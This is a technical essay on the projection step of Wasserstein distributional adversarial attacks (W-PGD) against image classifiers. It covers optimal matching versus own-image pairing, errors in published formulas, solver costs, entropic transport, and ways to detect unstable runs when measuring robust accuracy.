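Let two clean points with the same label lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and suppose the attack moves the first to 1.2 and the second to 0.1. The two have nearly traded places. Pairing each point with its own perturbed version gives, at p = 2,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.2^2+0.9^2}{2}}\approx 1.061.$$

The optimal matching pairs 0 with 0.1 and 1 with 1.2, which gives

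$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2+0.2^2}{2}}\approx 0.158.$$

Only the second number is the Wasserstein distance. The first comes from own-image pairing, which avoids the compute-heavy transport solver. The table shows the results of applying step 4 with each pairing. Its last column gives the Wasserstein distance between the perturbed set and the result. A projection should make this distance as small as possible.

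| δ | Pairing | Factor | Result | Distance from the perturbed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Own image | 0.471 | 0.566 and 0.576 | 0.551 |
| 0.5 | Optimal | 1 | 0.1 and 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Own image | 0.094 | 0.113 and 0.915 | 0.202 |
| 0.1 | Optimal | 0.632 | 0.063 and 1.126 | 0.058 |

At δ = 0.5 the perturbed set is already well inside the ball, so projecting with the optimal matching leaves it unchanged. Projecting with own-image pairing moves both points towards the middle. This increases the dataset's Wasserstein distance to the clean data from 0.158 to 0.5, although the projection is meant to reduce it.

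At δ = 0.1, projecting with either pairing gives a result exactly on the boundary of the ball, but the two results differ. With the optimal matching, the point near 1 stays to the right of its clean position, where the attack had put a point, while with own-image pairing it ends up on the left.

If the two points had different labels, the matching 0 → 0.1 and 1 → 1.2 would be forbidden. The true distance would then be 1.061, and the own-image rows would be correct.

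In the optimal rows, the new version of the clean point at 0 comes from the perturbed version of the other point. With photographs, this means blending a clean picture of one cat with an altered picture of another. The distributional threat model allows this because it restricts the collection of labelled images, regardless of which altered image came from which clean one.

### Why the result lies exactly on the boundary

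Suppose that every clean point travels in a straight line to its partner T(x), all of them start and arrive together, and each keeps a constant speed. At time t, between 0 and 1, the points are at

$$x_i^t=(1-t)\,x_i+t\,T(x_i).$$

The resulting distribution is P_t, where P₀ is the clean data P and P₁ is the perturbed data Q. The family P_t is called *displacement interpolation*, after a 1997 paper by McCann. Step 4 sets t = δ/d.

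*Statistical optimal transport* (2024) proves for order 2 that this path is a constant-speed geodesic. The reasoning works for any p and any norm. Pairing xᵢ with its position at time t gives distances of t‖T(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖, whose p-th-power average has the p-th root td. The Wasserstein distance is the minimum over all pairings, so

$$W_p(P,P_t)\le t\,d.$$

Pairing each position at time t with its destination gives, in the same way,

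$$W_p(P_t,Q)\le(1-t)\,d.$$

The two right-hand sides add up to d, and by the triangle inequality the two left-hand sides add up to at least W_p(P, Q) = d. Both inequalities are therefore equalities. Setting t = δ/d in the first gives W_p(P, P_t) = δ, so P_t lies on the boundary of the ball.

The argument uses the optimality of T to equate W_p(P, Q) with d. If the pairing is not optimal, the computed d is larger than the true distance. Scaling by δ/d still brings the dataset into the ball, but may leave it short of the boundary, with some of the budget unused.

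*Statistical optimal transport* contrasts displacement interpolation with the more familiar *mixture*. A mixture leaves weight 1 − t on the clean points and puts weight t on the perturbed ones, so no point moves part of the way. In the two-point example at δ = 0.1, a mixture with 40% of the weight on 0.1 and 1.2 also lies on the ball's boundary, but its distance from the perturbed set is 0.122, about twice the 0.058 for displacement interpolation.

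### Why nothing in the ball is nearer

Let R be any distribution in the ball. The triangle inequality gives W_p(P, Q) ≤ W_p(P, R) + W_p(R, Q), and W_p(P, R) is at most δ, so

$$W_p(R,Q)\ \ge\ W_p(P,Q)-W_p(P,R)\ \ge\ d-\delta.$$

The distribution from step 4 attains this bound, because (1 − δ/d)d = d − δ. So no distribution in the ball is closer to the perturbed data, even one that splits an image's weight among several places.

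However, other distributions may be just as near. One reason is that the optimal matching may not be unique. For example, the clean points could be at opposite corners of a unit square, (0, 0) and (1, 1), with the perturbed points at the other two corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving both points horizontally then costs the same as moving both vertically. With δ = 0.5, the horizontal matching gives (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), and the vertical one gives (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). Both results are 0.5 from the perturbed set. A solver returns only one of them, and a tiny change in the data can switch which one it returns.

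In Euclidean space, a point outside a ball has exactly one nearest point in it. *Handling congestion in crowd motion modeling* (2011) gives the standard argument for uniqueness, which is that if there were two nearest points, the point halfway between them would be nearer. The argument works in spaces of non-positive curvature, where triangles are no fatter than on a flat sheet. In the square, there are two midpoints between the projections, and neither is a nearer point in the ball. The midpoint at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75) is inside the ball but 0.79 from the perturbed set. The one at (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) is only 0.35 from the perturbed set but lies outside the ball.

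Even with a unique matching, there can be several nearest distributions at p = 1. Suppose the clean points are 0 and 10, the perturbed points are 1 and 11, and δ = 0.5. Step 4 shrinks both moves equally, giving 0.5 and 10.5. Leaving the first point at 1 and returning the second to 10 gives a distribution that is just as near, because at p = 1 only the sum of the moves matters.

When 1 < p < ∞ and the distance between images is Euclidean, the nearest distribution is unique whenever the optimal coupling is. *Statistical optimal transport* states that the coupling is unique at order 2 if the starting distribution has a density. A finite test set has no density, but exact ties like those in the square should be rare among real photographs.

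### The minimum missing from the printed formulas

Steps 3 and 4 amount to multiplying every displacement by

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{\delta}{d}\right).$$

Neither of the two papers that present the attack prints this factor. Bai and colleagues print δ/d without the minimum, both in their text and in their pseudocode. He and colleagues, who pair each sample with its own perturbed version, print max(1, δ/d). The three rules differ as follows:

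| Factor | Distance after the step if d = δ/2 | Distance after the step if d = 2δ |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, δ/d) | δ/2 | δ |
| δ/d | δ | δ |
| max(1, δ/d) | δ | 2δ |

The factor δ/d pulls back a dataset that has gone too far, but it also stretches one that is still inside the ball. The dataset always ends on the boundary, so the attack stays within its budget, and any accuracy it produces is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. But the stretching changes the attack's path. The first gradient step from the clean data has length α, which is normally a small fraction of δ. The printed formula stretches this step to δ, which turns it into the one-step attack from the previous section. In later steps, stretching can also push images that the network already misclassifies further from their clean versions, which ReDLR was meant to prevent. If every gradient is zero, the data don't move, so d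 is zero and the formula divides by zero.

The maximum is a more serious error, because it never pulls the samples back. He and colleagues say that the step returns the samples to the ball, so the maximum is almost certainly a misprint for the minimum. Their experiments use 20 steps of size 0.2δ. Under the printed rule, the first step would be stretched from 0.2δ to δ, and the remaining 19 could each add 0.2δ without correction. The attack could finish at 4.8δ, nearly five times its nominal budget.

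Both groups have released code, and an error in a paper may not be in the code. Running each implementation's projection on two test inputs, one with d = δ/2 and one with d = 2δ, would show which row of the table it follows.

The losses published by He and colleagues provide a second check on whether W-PGD kept to its budget. Between δ = 0 and δ = 0.01, the loss under the attack rose by 3.62 per unit of budget, which should be close to the sensitivity Υ at a budget this small. A Υ of about 3.6 would mean that the attack kept to its budget, while one nearer 0.75 would mean that it travelled 4.8 times as far as it should have.

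### Keeping pixel values in range

Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, and a gradient step can push them outside that range. If the attacker clips the perturbed images to the range before matching, the projection can't undo this. Each new value is

$$(1-t)\,x_{ij}+t\,T(x_i)_j,\qquad t=\min\!\left(1,\frac{\delta}{d}\right),$$

where j indexes the pixel values. This is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

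Bai and colleagues' pseudocode clips after rescaling instead. With their printed factor, some clipping at the end is necessary because δ/d can exceed 1 and carry a value past T(xᵢ)ⱼ and out of range. This clipping can't take the dataset out of the ball, because the clean value is between 0 and 1 and clipping only brings the new value closer to it. But it can leave part of the budget unused.

Suppose two one-pixel images have clean values of 0.9 and 0.5, and a gradient step moves them to 1.3 and 0.7. Let p = 2 and δ = 0.15. The table uses the corrected factor in both orders.

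| Order | Factor | Final values | Distance from the clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | 0.474 | 1.000 and 0.595 | 0.097 |
| Clip, then rescale | 0.949 | 0.995 and 0.690 | 0.150 |

If the attacker rescales first, the move to 1.3 counts against the budget even though the pixel can't reach that value. The second image then loses half of its displacement unnecessarily. Clipping first lets the attacker use the full budget.

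However, clipping first doesn't always find the permissible dataset nearest to the unclipped one. In this example, the nearest would be 1.000 and 0.687. The nearest-point proof covers only the ball, and a pixel range adds a second constraint.

Saving the attacked images adds a third constraint, because an ordinary image file allows only 256 levels per value. *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance and the Wasserstein Projection Problem* points out that the straight-line path generally isn't defined on a grid, since the points in between are not on the grid. The attacker therefore has to round, and rounding to the nearest level changes a value by up to 1/510. At r = ∞ this can add 1/510 to the dataset's distance, or 6% of a budget of 8/255. At r = 2 it can add 0.11 for CIFAR-10 images, or 22% of the usual budget of 1/2. Rounding each value towards its clean counterpart avoids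 the problem because it never increases the displacement.

### Rescaling and clipping at p = r = ∞

When p and r are both infinite, the budget limits only the largest pixel change in the dataset. Ordinary PGD clips each change separately, whereas step 4 multiplies every change in every image by the same factor. Here are both operations on two images of two pixels each, with δ = 0.02. The images are far enough apart that the optimal matching pairs each with its own perturbed version.

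| | Changes to image A | Changes to image B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.04, +0.01 | −0.02, +0.03 |
| After rescaling by 0.5 | +0.02, +0.005 | −0.01, +0.015 |
| After clipping | +0.02, +0.01 | −0.02, +0.02 |

Both results are on the boundary and 0.02 from the perturbed set, the smallest possible distance, so each is a projection in the strict sense. But clipping preserves every change that was already within the limit, whereas rescaling halves them all because of a single pixel in image A.

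The difference between rescaling and clipping builds up over many steps. With δ = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, once any pixel in the dataset has reached the limit and its gradient keeps the same sign, each step takes that pixel to 10/255. Rescaling then multiplies every change in the dataset by 0.8. This returns the pixel to 8/255, but it also shrinks the changes to images that have stopped moving. An image that the network already misclassifies has no gradient under ReDLR, so clipping would leave it where it was, while rescaling removes a fifth of its displacement at every step. After ten such steps only 11% would be left. Well before that, the network may classify the image correctly again, and the attack would have to start moving it again.

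Bai and colleagues state that at p = r = ∞ their attack is exactly FGSM with one step and PGD with several. For a single step of size δ, this is true whether the projection clips or rescales, because no change exceeds δ and so the projection changes nothing. For several steps, it is true only if the projection clips, but the projection in their appendix rescales. Code meant to reproduce ordinary PGD as a special case therefore needs a separate branch for p = ∞.

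At finite p, clipping every image to within δ of its clean version would also bring the dataset into the ball, but it would reimpose the pointwise limit and prevent images from sharing the budget. Scaling all displacements by the common factor preserves their ratios, and so keeps the uneven allocation that the gradient steps produced.

Within a single image, clipping remains useful at r = ∞ even when p is finite. Suppose the common factor is 0.5 and an image's largest pixel change is 0.04, so its distance has to fall to 0.02. The attacker can halve all the pixel changes, or clip them at 0.02 and leave the smaller ones intact. Both options use the same budget and lie equally close to the perturbed set, because the distance at r = ∞ depends only on the largest change. But clipping preserves more of the perturbation, and to first order every pixel change that follows the sign of its gradient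 raises the loss, including the small ones.

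## The cost of the matching and the cheaper pairing used in practice

The optimal matching can change whenever the perturbed images move, so W-PGD has to recompute it after every gradient step. Bai and colleagues judged that this took too much computation and used own-image pairing in their experiments. But on CIFAR-10, exact matching takes much less computation than it first appears to.

### Counting the work

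The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. A solver that matches them all at once needs the cost of every possible pair, which is 100 million entries, or 800 MB at eight bytes each. Exact assignment algorithms take on the order of N³ operations in the worst case, or 10¹² for N = 10,000, and a 50-step attack repeats the matching 50 times.

The attacker can match the images of each label separately. The test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, so the full problem splits into ten problems of 1,000 images. Each has a million entries and takes on the order of 10⁹ operations. Together they have a tenth of the entries of the full problem and take a hundredth of the operations.

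After the split, computing the cost matrices takes more operations than finding the assignment. Each entry requires comparing 3,072 pixel values, so the ten matrices take about 3 × 10¹⁰ subtractions, while the matching takes 10¹⁰ operations. A GPU can do the subtractions in parallel. At r = 2, a matrix multiplication can replace most of them, because ‖x − x′‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2⟨x, x′⟩.

### How long exact solvers take

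Kamenetsky (2026), in *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching*, timed SciPy's assignment routine on a two-core machine. Matching took 0.06 seconds for 1,000 points and 11.5 seconds for 8,000. The time grew roughly as the number of points to the power 2.55, which suggests about 20 seconds for 10,000 points.

| | One problem of 10,000 | Ten problems of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost entries | 10⁸ | 10⁷ |
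| Operations (order of N³) | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ |
| Time per matching | about 20 s (extrapolated) | about 0.6 s |
| Time for 50 steps | about 17 minutes | about 30 s |

Bai and colleagues report that their 50-step attacks took between 1 and 12 hours on a single GPU, so even the fastest averaged 72 seconds per step. An extra 0.6 seconds per step would have lengthened that run by less than 1%. They don't say which solver they had in mind when they said the matching requires a lot of computation, or whether they considered splitting the problem by label.

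Kamenetsky's figures come from single runs on points in a plane, and photographs may produce cost matrices that take longer to solve. *Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts* (Yavlovich, Agbaria and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard exact solvers can take up to 11 times as long in the worst case as in the best. If every matching took 11 times as long as in Kamenetsky's test, 50 steps would take five and a half minutes, which is under a tenth of the time taken by the shortest attack.

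Yavlovich and colleagues also sped up exact matching by training a small network to predict a good starting point for the solver. With random costs, their method solved problems of size 1,024 in 18 milliseconds and problems of size 16,384 in 10.9 seconds. SciPy took about twice as long at the larger size. The answer is exact even if the prediction is poor, because the solver continues until it has proved its matching optimal.

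The time the matching takes is an obstacle when the attack is part of a training loop and there are no labels to split by. He et al. trained their hedging networks on 100,000 simulated price paths in batches of 10,000, with 20 attack steps for every network update. For one market model, the adversarial phase lasted 400 epochs, or 80,000 projections. At 20 seconds each, the matching alone would take about 18 days, whereas their whole training run took around 10 hours with own-image pairing.

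### Own-image pairing never breaks the budget

Let x′ᵢ be the perturbed version of the clean image xᵢ. Own-image pairing measures the distance between the two datasets as

$$d_{\text{own}}=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x'_i-x_i\|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

The Wasserstein distance is the minimum of this kind of average over all permitted pairings, and own-image pairing is one of them. So

$$W_p\le d_{\text{own}}.$$

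He and colleagues prove the same inequality by writing the pairing as a coupling. If the attacker multiplies every displacement by min(1, δ/d_own), the own-image distance becomes at most δ, so the Wasserstein distance is also at most δ. The accuracies that Bai and colleagues published are therefore valid upper bounds on robust accuracy.

Own-image pairing also allows every perturbed dataset that the exact matching allows. Accuracy depends only on which labelled images the perturbed set contains, not on which clean image each one came from, so renumbering the images doesn't change it. Any set of n equally weighted images in the Wasserstein ball can be renumbered so that each image has the same number as its partner in the optimal matching. The own-image distance of the renumbered set then equals its Wasserstein distance, so it meets the own-image budget too. This budget excludes only distributions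 that split an image's weight or give the images unequal weights, and a gradient attack that moves images whole can't reach those.

The pairing can still change the path the attack takes. When two points trade places, as in the previous section's example, the pairing can cause the projection to pull back a dataset that is already inside the ball. The attack could have reached the same perturbed set by moving each point a short way, but it can't reach it by swapping the two points.

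Because Bai and colleagues always used own-image pairing, their results don't test the matching step. Exact matching might give a lower accuracy than they reported, or a higher one if the attack takes a different path to a worse local maximum. How often the two attacks would differ depends on how far the images move compared with the distances between them.

### When own-image pairing is optimal

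Own-image pairing is optimal if no image moves further than half the smallest distance between two clean images with the same label. A slightly weaker condition is enough, in which each image has its own limit. Let mⱼ be the distance from xⱼ to the nearest other clean image with its label, and suppose that xⱼ moves by dⱼ ≤ mⱼ/2. By the triangle inequality, any other clean image xᵢ with that label satisfies

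$$\|x_i-x'_j\|\ \ge\ \|x_i-x_j\|-\|x_j-x'_j\|\ \ge\ m_j-d_j\ \ge\ d_j.$$

So the clean version of x′ⱼ is at least as close to it as any other permitted partner. If this holds for every image, no other permitted pairing has a lower average distance. The proof works for every p, including ∞, and for every norm.

The limit of one half can't be raised. If points at 0 and 1 each move 0.6 towards the other, they end at 0.6 and 0.4. Pairing each point with its own image gives a distance of 0.6, but swapping the partners gives 0.4.

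Larger moves don't necessarily make a swap worthwhile. At p = r = 2, exchanging the partners of images i and j lowers the cost only if

$$\langle x_i-x_j,\ x'_i-x'_j\rangle<0,$$

which means that the line from one image to the other has turned by more than 90 degrees. The two images have to move past each other along the direction that separates them. A perturbation that follows the loss gradient has no obvious reason to point at another photograph in the same class, so I would expect swaps to be rarer than the half-distance condition suggests.

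With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of δ = 1/2 at r = 2, images that move by exactly δ satisfy the condition if their nearest neighbours are at least 1 away. Two images are already that far apart if their pixel values differ by 0.018 in root mean square, which is under five brightness levels out of 255. If the difference is 0.1, they are 5.5 apart, and each can move 2.77 before the condition fails.

Some images move further than δ because they share the budget, but only a few can move much further. At most n/kᵖ images can move more than k × δ. With p = 2 and δ = 1/2, at most 325 of the 10,000 test images can move more than 2.77. With p = 2, r = ∞ and δ = 8/255, at most 625 can move more than 32/255. The condition can fail at that distance only if another image with the same label is within 64/255 at every one of the 3,072 pixel values, which should be rare among different photographs.

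Near-duplicates are the likely exception, for example two crops of the same picture. A single such pair breaks the condition for the dataset as a whole, but the effect on the measured distance is limited. Suppose the optimal matching gives x′ᵢ to the clean image x_σ(i) instead of xᵢ. Applying the triangle inequality to each image, and then to the averages, gives

$$d_{\text{own}}\ \le\ W_p+\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i-x_{\sigma(i)}\|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

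If 1% of the images swap partners with near-duplicates at most 0.5 away, the last term is at most 0.05 at p = r = 2, so own-image pairing overstates the distance by no more than a tenth of the usual budget. For exact duplicates the term is zero, because swapping identical clean images doesn't change the distance.

A tester can check whether own-image pairing is optimal for a particular attack without running a solver. The p-th-power average of the distances from each perturbed image to its nearest clean image with the same label is a lower bound on W_p, because no pairing can do better than giving every image its nearest partner. If this bound equals d_own, own-image pairing is optimal. In the example where two points trade places, the lower bound is 0.158, far below the d_own of 1.061. Kamenetsky uses a more general bound, which subtracts a value assigned to each clean point before taking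 the minimum. It can stay tight when several perturbed images have the same nearest partner.

These estimates suggest that exact matching would have changed little in Bai and colleagues' experiments. But they depend on assumed distances between images, and a direct comparison of the two attacks would take little compute.

### Mini-batches

Dividing the dataset into batches and projecting each one separately also saves work. If the batches are equal in size and each stays within distance δ of its clean version, the p-th-power average over the whole dataset is at most δᵖ, so the full dataset is in the ball as well.

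The drawback is that the attacker can't use budget left over from one batch in another. The four images from the first section are at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 from misclassification, and with δ = 0.5 and p = 2 the attacker could flip three of them. If they are split into two batches of two, the squared distances moved in each batch can total at most 0.5. When 0.2 and 2.0 are together, the attacker flips the first and has 0.46 left, but the second needs 4. Flipping both images in the other batch would take 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, so the attacker flips only one, and accuracy is 50% instead of 25%. With either of the other two ways of forming the batches, the attacker still flips three images.

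Batches of one image reproduce the pointwise threat model. Large random batches should lose little, because each contains a similar mix of easy and hard images.

The attacker can avoid the loss by matching within batches but computing a single distance, and a single scaling factor, for the whole dataset. Any permitted pairing gives an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, so the attack stays within the budget, as it does with own-image pairing, which is the same method with batches of one. The attacker can also compute the gradients in batches, store them and apply the update to all the images together. For the CIFAR-10 test set, the stored gradients take about 123 MB in single precision.

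Mini-batches are more useful when there are too many points for a full matching to be practical. *CT-OT Flow* (2025), which uses transport to estimate finer time labels for snapshot data, handled 100,000 points in about 30 seconds with batches of 1,000. That time covers the whole labelling procedure, including its repeated matchings.

### Entropic transport

Many machine-learning programs compute transport approximately by adding a penalty to the cost. For a table P whose entry P_ij is the weight that moves from clean point i to perturbed point j, they minimize

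$$\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}.$$

Here C_ij is the cost of pairing i with j, and ε sets the strength of the penalty, which favours spreading weight over many pairs. The usual method, the Sinkhorn algorithm, starts from a table with entries exp(−C_ij/ε) and alternately rescales its rows and columns until they have the required sums. These operations run well on GPUs.

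This approach has no clear advantage at the size of one CIFAR-10 class. Kamenetsky compared it with exact matching on 1,000 points, using both the ordinary Sinkhorn algorithm and Greenkhorn, a variant that updates one row or column at a time. The penalty is given as a fraction of the average cost.

| Penalty ε / average cost | Excess transport cost | Sinkhorn time | Greenkhorn time |
|---|---|---|---|
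| 0.05 | 91.4% | 32 s | 25 s |
| 0.02 | 24.2% | 111 s | 77 s |
| 0.01 | 8.6% | 221 s | 151 s |

SciPy found the exact matching in 0.06 seconds. Kamenetsky's entropic code was untuned and ran on a single thread, so the gap would be smaller with a good GPU implementation. In the *CT-OT Flow* benchmarks, Sinkhorn on an A100 GPU was faster than an exact solver on a CPU only above 10,000 points, and Sinkhorn ran out of memory near 30,000. The exact solver used a network simplex method for general transport problems, not a dedicated assignment routine.

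For this attack, the blurring is a bigger problem than the speed. In the earlier example, the clean points are 0 and 1 and the perturbed points are 0.1 and 1.2. With squared distance as the cost and ε = 0.5, the entropic table sends only 90% of each clean point's weight to its optimal partner and 10% to the other perturbed point. This raises the root-mean-square distance from 0.158 to 0.367. Averaging the destinations to get one new position for each point gives 0.21 and 1.09, neither of which the gradient step produced. With photographs, each result would be a blend of several images.

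Even two identical datasets appear to be some distance apart. If the perturbed points are also 0 and 1, the same ε gives a distance of 0.345 instead of 0. An attacker with δ = 0.1 would have to shrink displacements that are already within the budget. The attack would still stay within the budget, because the entropic table is a valid coupling and overstates the distance, but much of the budget would go unused. Adversarial budgets are small compared with the distances between photographs, so the attacker needs a very small ε, and the Sinkhorn algorithm is slowest when ε is very small.

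One can also round the table to a one-to-one matching. In Kamenetsky's test with 500 points and the smallest penalty in the table, rounding increased the excess cost from 5.4% to 10.9%.

### Restricting the adversary to Gaussians

An attacker restricted to distributions with a simple formula doesn't have to solve the matching problem. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses this restriction to study in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt. In the paper's synthetic experiments, each task is a linear regression with a vector of d weights, and the attacker shifts the task distribution.

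The clean distribution is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction. The adversary may choose another Gaussian with mean μ and the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The order-2 Wasserstein distance between them is

$$w=\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+d\,(\sigma-1)^2}.$$

When w exceeds δ, the projection is

$$\mu\leftarrow\frac{\delta}{w}\,\mu,\qquad \sigma\leftarrow 1+\frac{\delta}{w}\,(\sigma-1).$$

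For example, with d = 20, a mean of length 0.6 and σ = 1.2, the distance is √(0.36 + 0.8) ≈ 1.077. For δ = 0.5 the factor is 0.464, so the mean's length shrinks to 0.279 and σ shrinks to 1.093.

This is the same projection as in W-PGD, applied to infinitely many points. The optimal map sends each point x to μ + σx. Moving every point a fraction t of the way there sends x to tμ + (1 + t(σ − 1))x, so the resulting distribution is again Gaussian. Setting t = δ/w gives the two updates above. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as the closest Gaussian of this type in the ball. By the nearest-point argument from the previous section, no other distribution in the ball is closer, Gaussian or not.

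The projection now updates only 21 numbers, but the adversary is far weaker. It can shift all the tasks by the same amount and scale their spread, but it can't target the tasks where the model is most vulnerable. Applied to photographs, the same map would add one fixed pattern to every image and scale all the pixel values by a common factor, so the attacker could no longer choose how far to move each image.

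## How the projection becomes unstable and how to check a run

Most failures in a W-PGD run weaken the attack, so the measured accuracy is a looser upper bound on robust accuracy. A few mistakes let the dataset leave the ball, and then the measured accuracy isn't a bound. Published experiments show the effects of small batches, a poor loss and a large budget. Two other failures, matching switches and successes undone by rescaling, follow from the algebra of the projection, but neither Bai and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested for them.

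### Matching switches

Let two clean points with the same label lie at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the perturbed points at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Every clean point is √0.5 ≈ 0.707 from every perturbed point, so the two possible matchings cost the same. With δ = 0.3 the projection multiplies displacements by 0.3/0.707 ≈ 0.424, and the result depends on which matching the solver returns:

| Partner of (0, 0) | New version of (0, 0) | New version of (1, 0) |
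|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.212, 0.212) | (0.788, −0.212) |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (0.212, −0.212) | (0.788, 0.212) |

Each point's new version differs by 0.424 between the two rows. At p = 2, the solver pairs the upper perturbed point with (0, 0) if that point is at (0.49, 0.5), and with (1, 0) if it is at (0.51, 0.5). A change of 0.02 in one coordinate thus moves both projected points by about 0.43, and the attacker can learn little about the loss after the jump from gradients computed before it.

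A small budget limits the damage, because both results lie within δ of the clean data and so within 2δ of each other. A small budget also keeps the attack away from the tie, which is 0.707 from the clean data. Before each projection, the dataset is at most δ + α from the clean data, where α is the step size. With δ = 0.3, the attack could reach the tie only with a step of at least 0.407, which is larger than the whole budget.

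In a large dataset this protection is weaker, because δ is an average and a few images can move much further. A switch can't happen there if the condition from the previous section holds, which is that no image moves more than half the distance to its nearest neighbour with the same label. If one close pair among 10,000 images switches at p = 2, the dataset as a whole moves by only 1.4% of that pair's jump.

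A tester can detect a switch in pairing by measuring how far the images move in one iteration. When each image is paired with its own original, the gradient step moves the dataset by α, and the projection moves it by at most α more because the dataset started inside the ball. If the images have moved by more than 2α (as a p-th-power average, image by image), some of them have been paired with other images' originals.

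Own-image pairing removes the problem. An attacker who wants the exact matching can keep the old pairing until a new one has a clearly lower transport cost, and the attack still stays within the budget. Entropic transport also smooths out the jump, but approximate projections can weaken the attack. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* reports that, in the pixel-mass threat model, projected Sinkhorn is sometimes too crude and produces suboptimal attacks.

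### Successes undone by rescaling

The projection shortens every displacement by the same factor, including those that have only just succeeded. Suppose two inputs have decision boundaries at distances 1 and 3, and the attack has moved them 1.05 and 2.5. At p = 2 the distance from the clean data is

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{1.05^2+2.5^2}{2}}\approx 1.92.$$

With δ = 1.5 the factor is 0.78, which shrinks the displacements to 0.82 and 1.96. The network classifies the first input correctly again, so accuracy returns to 100%. The attack could not have changed the second input's classification, because the squared distance to its boundary is 3² = 9 and the squared distances can total only 2 × 1.5² = 4.5. Moving the first input by 1.05 and leaving the second alone would have been well within the budget.

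Over many steps this can make the accuracy swing widely. Take the four images from the first section, at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 from misclassification, with p = 2 and δ = 0.5. An attacker who moves images whole can flip at most three of them. Suppose the loss has the same slope at every correctly classified image and, like ReDLR, is flat at every misclassified one. Let α = 0.06. The table shows how far W-PGD has moved each image after the projection.

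| Step | Boundary at 0.2 | Boundary at 0.4 | Boundary at 0.6 | Boundary at 2.0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 75% |
| 7 | 0.240 | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.448 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.238 | 0.443 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.220 | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 50% |
| 11 | 0.199 | 0.372 | 0.589 | 0.690 | 100% |
| 12 | 0.233 | 0.388 | 0.584 | 0.674 | 75% |

The attack does best at step 9, where it reduces accuracy to 25%. This is also the first step at which the projection has to shorten any perturbation. After that, the gradient step moves only the unreachable image, and the rescaling shrinks the perturbations of the other three to stay within the budget. By step 11 all three are correctly classified again, so a tester who stopped there would report 100% accuracy.

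The remedy is to record the model's accuracy after every projection and keep the perturbed dataset with the lowest accuracy. All the images should come from the same step, because images saved at different steps may together exceed the budget. In ordinary PGD, the tester can instead save each image separately at the first step where the model misclassifies it.

The attacker can also restore the clean versions of images it has no hope of fooling. Doing this for the fourth image after step 9 leaves the accuracy at 25% and reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0.40. The next section covers two more thorough remedies, WDA and a version of W-PGD with a separate variable for each image's distance.

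### Steps that are too short or too long

The dataset's own-image distance can grow by at most α per step. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) used 20 steps of δ/20 for its training attack. These add up to exactly δ, so a projection that uses the factor min(1, δ/d) never changes the images. The attack reaches the boundary of the ball only if every step moves the same images in the same directions and proportions. Suppose all images move equally for ten steps, the predictions for half of them then flip, and the other half receive all the movement for the remaining ten steps. At p = 2 the final distance is 0.92δ, which leaves about 15% of the squared budget unused.

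Long steps make the projection more likely to undo successful attacks. One step of size α can take the dataset to a distance of δ + α, so the projection may multiply displacements by as little as δ/(δ + α). With the step of 0.2δ that He and colleagues used, this factor is 0.83, and an image that had gone less than 20% past its boundary distance can return to the original side. With α = δ/20, the margin is 5%.

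One compromise is to start with long steps and shorten them. Auto-PGD, one of the pointwise attacks in AutoAttack, halves its step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. The same rule works under a shared budget if the best point is chosen for the whole dataset rather than for each example.

Published accuracies for identical networks, all at p = 2, r = ∞ and δ = 8/255, give a rough idea of how much the settings matter. Le and colleagues reran W-PGD with its default settings on two small networks and got 46.71% and 44.26%, almost exactly the 46.58% and 44.26% in the 2023 paper by Bai and colleagues. The results of the 20-step attack in the 2025 paper differ more from earlier figures. It left a network by Gowal and colleagues at 50.99%, compared with 48.51% under the 50-step attack of 2023, and one by Cui and colleagues at 53.16%, compared with 50.96% in Le and colleagues'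 rerun. For a network by Wang and colleagues, the figures were nearly the same (52.14% and 52.34%). The number of steps may not be the only setting that changed, but a tester should expect differences of about two percentage points from settings alone.

### Zero and near-zero gradients

Under ReDLR, every misclassified image has a zero gradient. If all the images are misclassified, Υ is zero and the step formula divides by zero. The attack has then finished, so the code should stop.

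A more misleading error can occur at r = 2, where the step direction is g/‖g‖₂. Code that computes this direction separately divides zero by zero at every misclassified image. The undefined value enters the distance d, and the common factor δ/d can then spread it to the whole dataset. Some libraries don't raise an error at this point. NumPy's argmax, for example, returns the position of the first undefined score, so the predicted class is always the first one. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 would then be 10%, which looks like a very successful attack. At p = r = 2 the code can avoid the division by computing the step as αg/Υ. In every case it should check the images for undefined values before counting errors.

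Tiny but nonzero gradients cause a problem that ordinary PGD doesn't have. With r = ∞, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes a full step even where the loss is almost flat. At p = 2, an image whose gradient norm is a thousandth of another's moves a thousandth as far. It may be on a small plateau close to a decision boundary that the attack never reaches. A group of correctly classified images that have barely moved suggests this problem.

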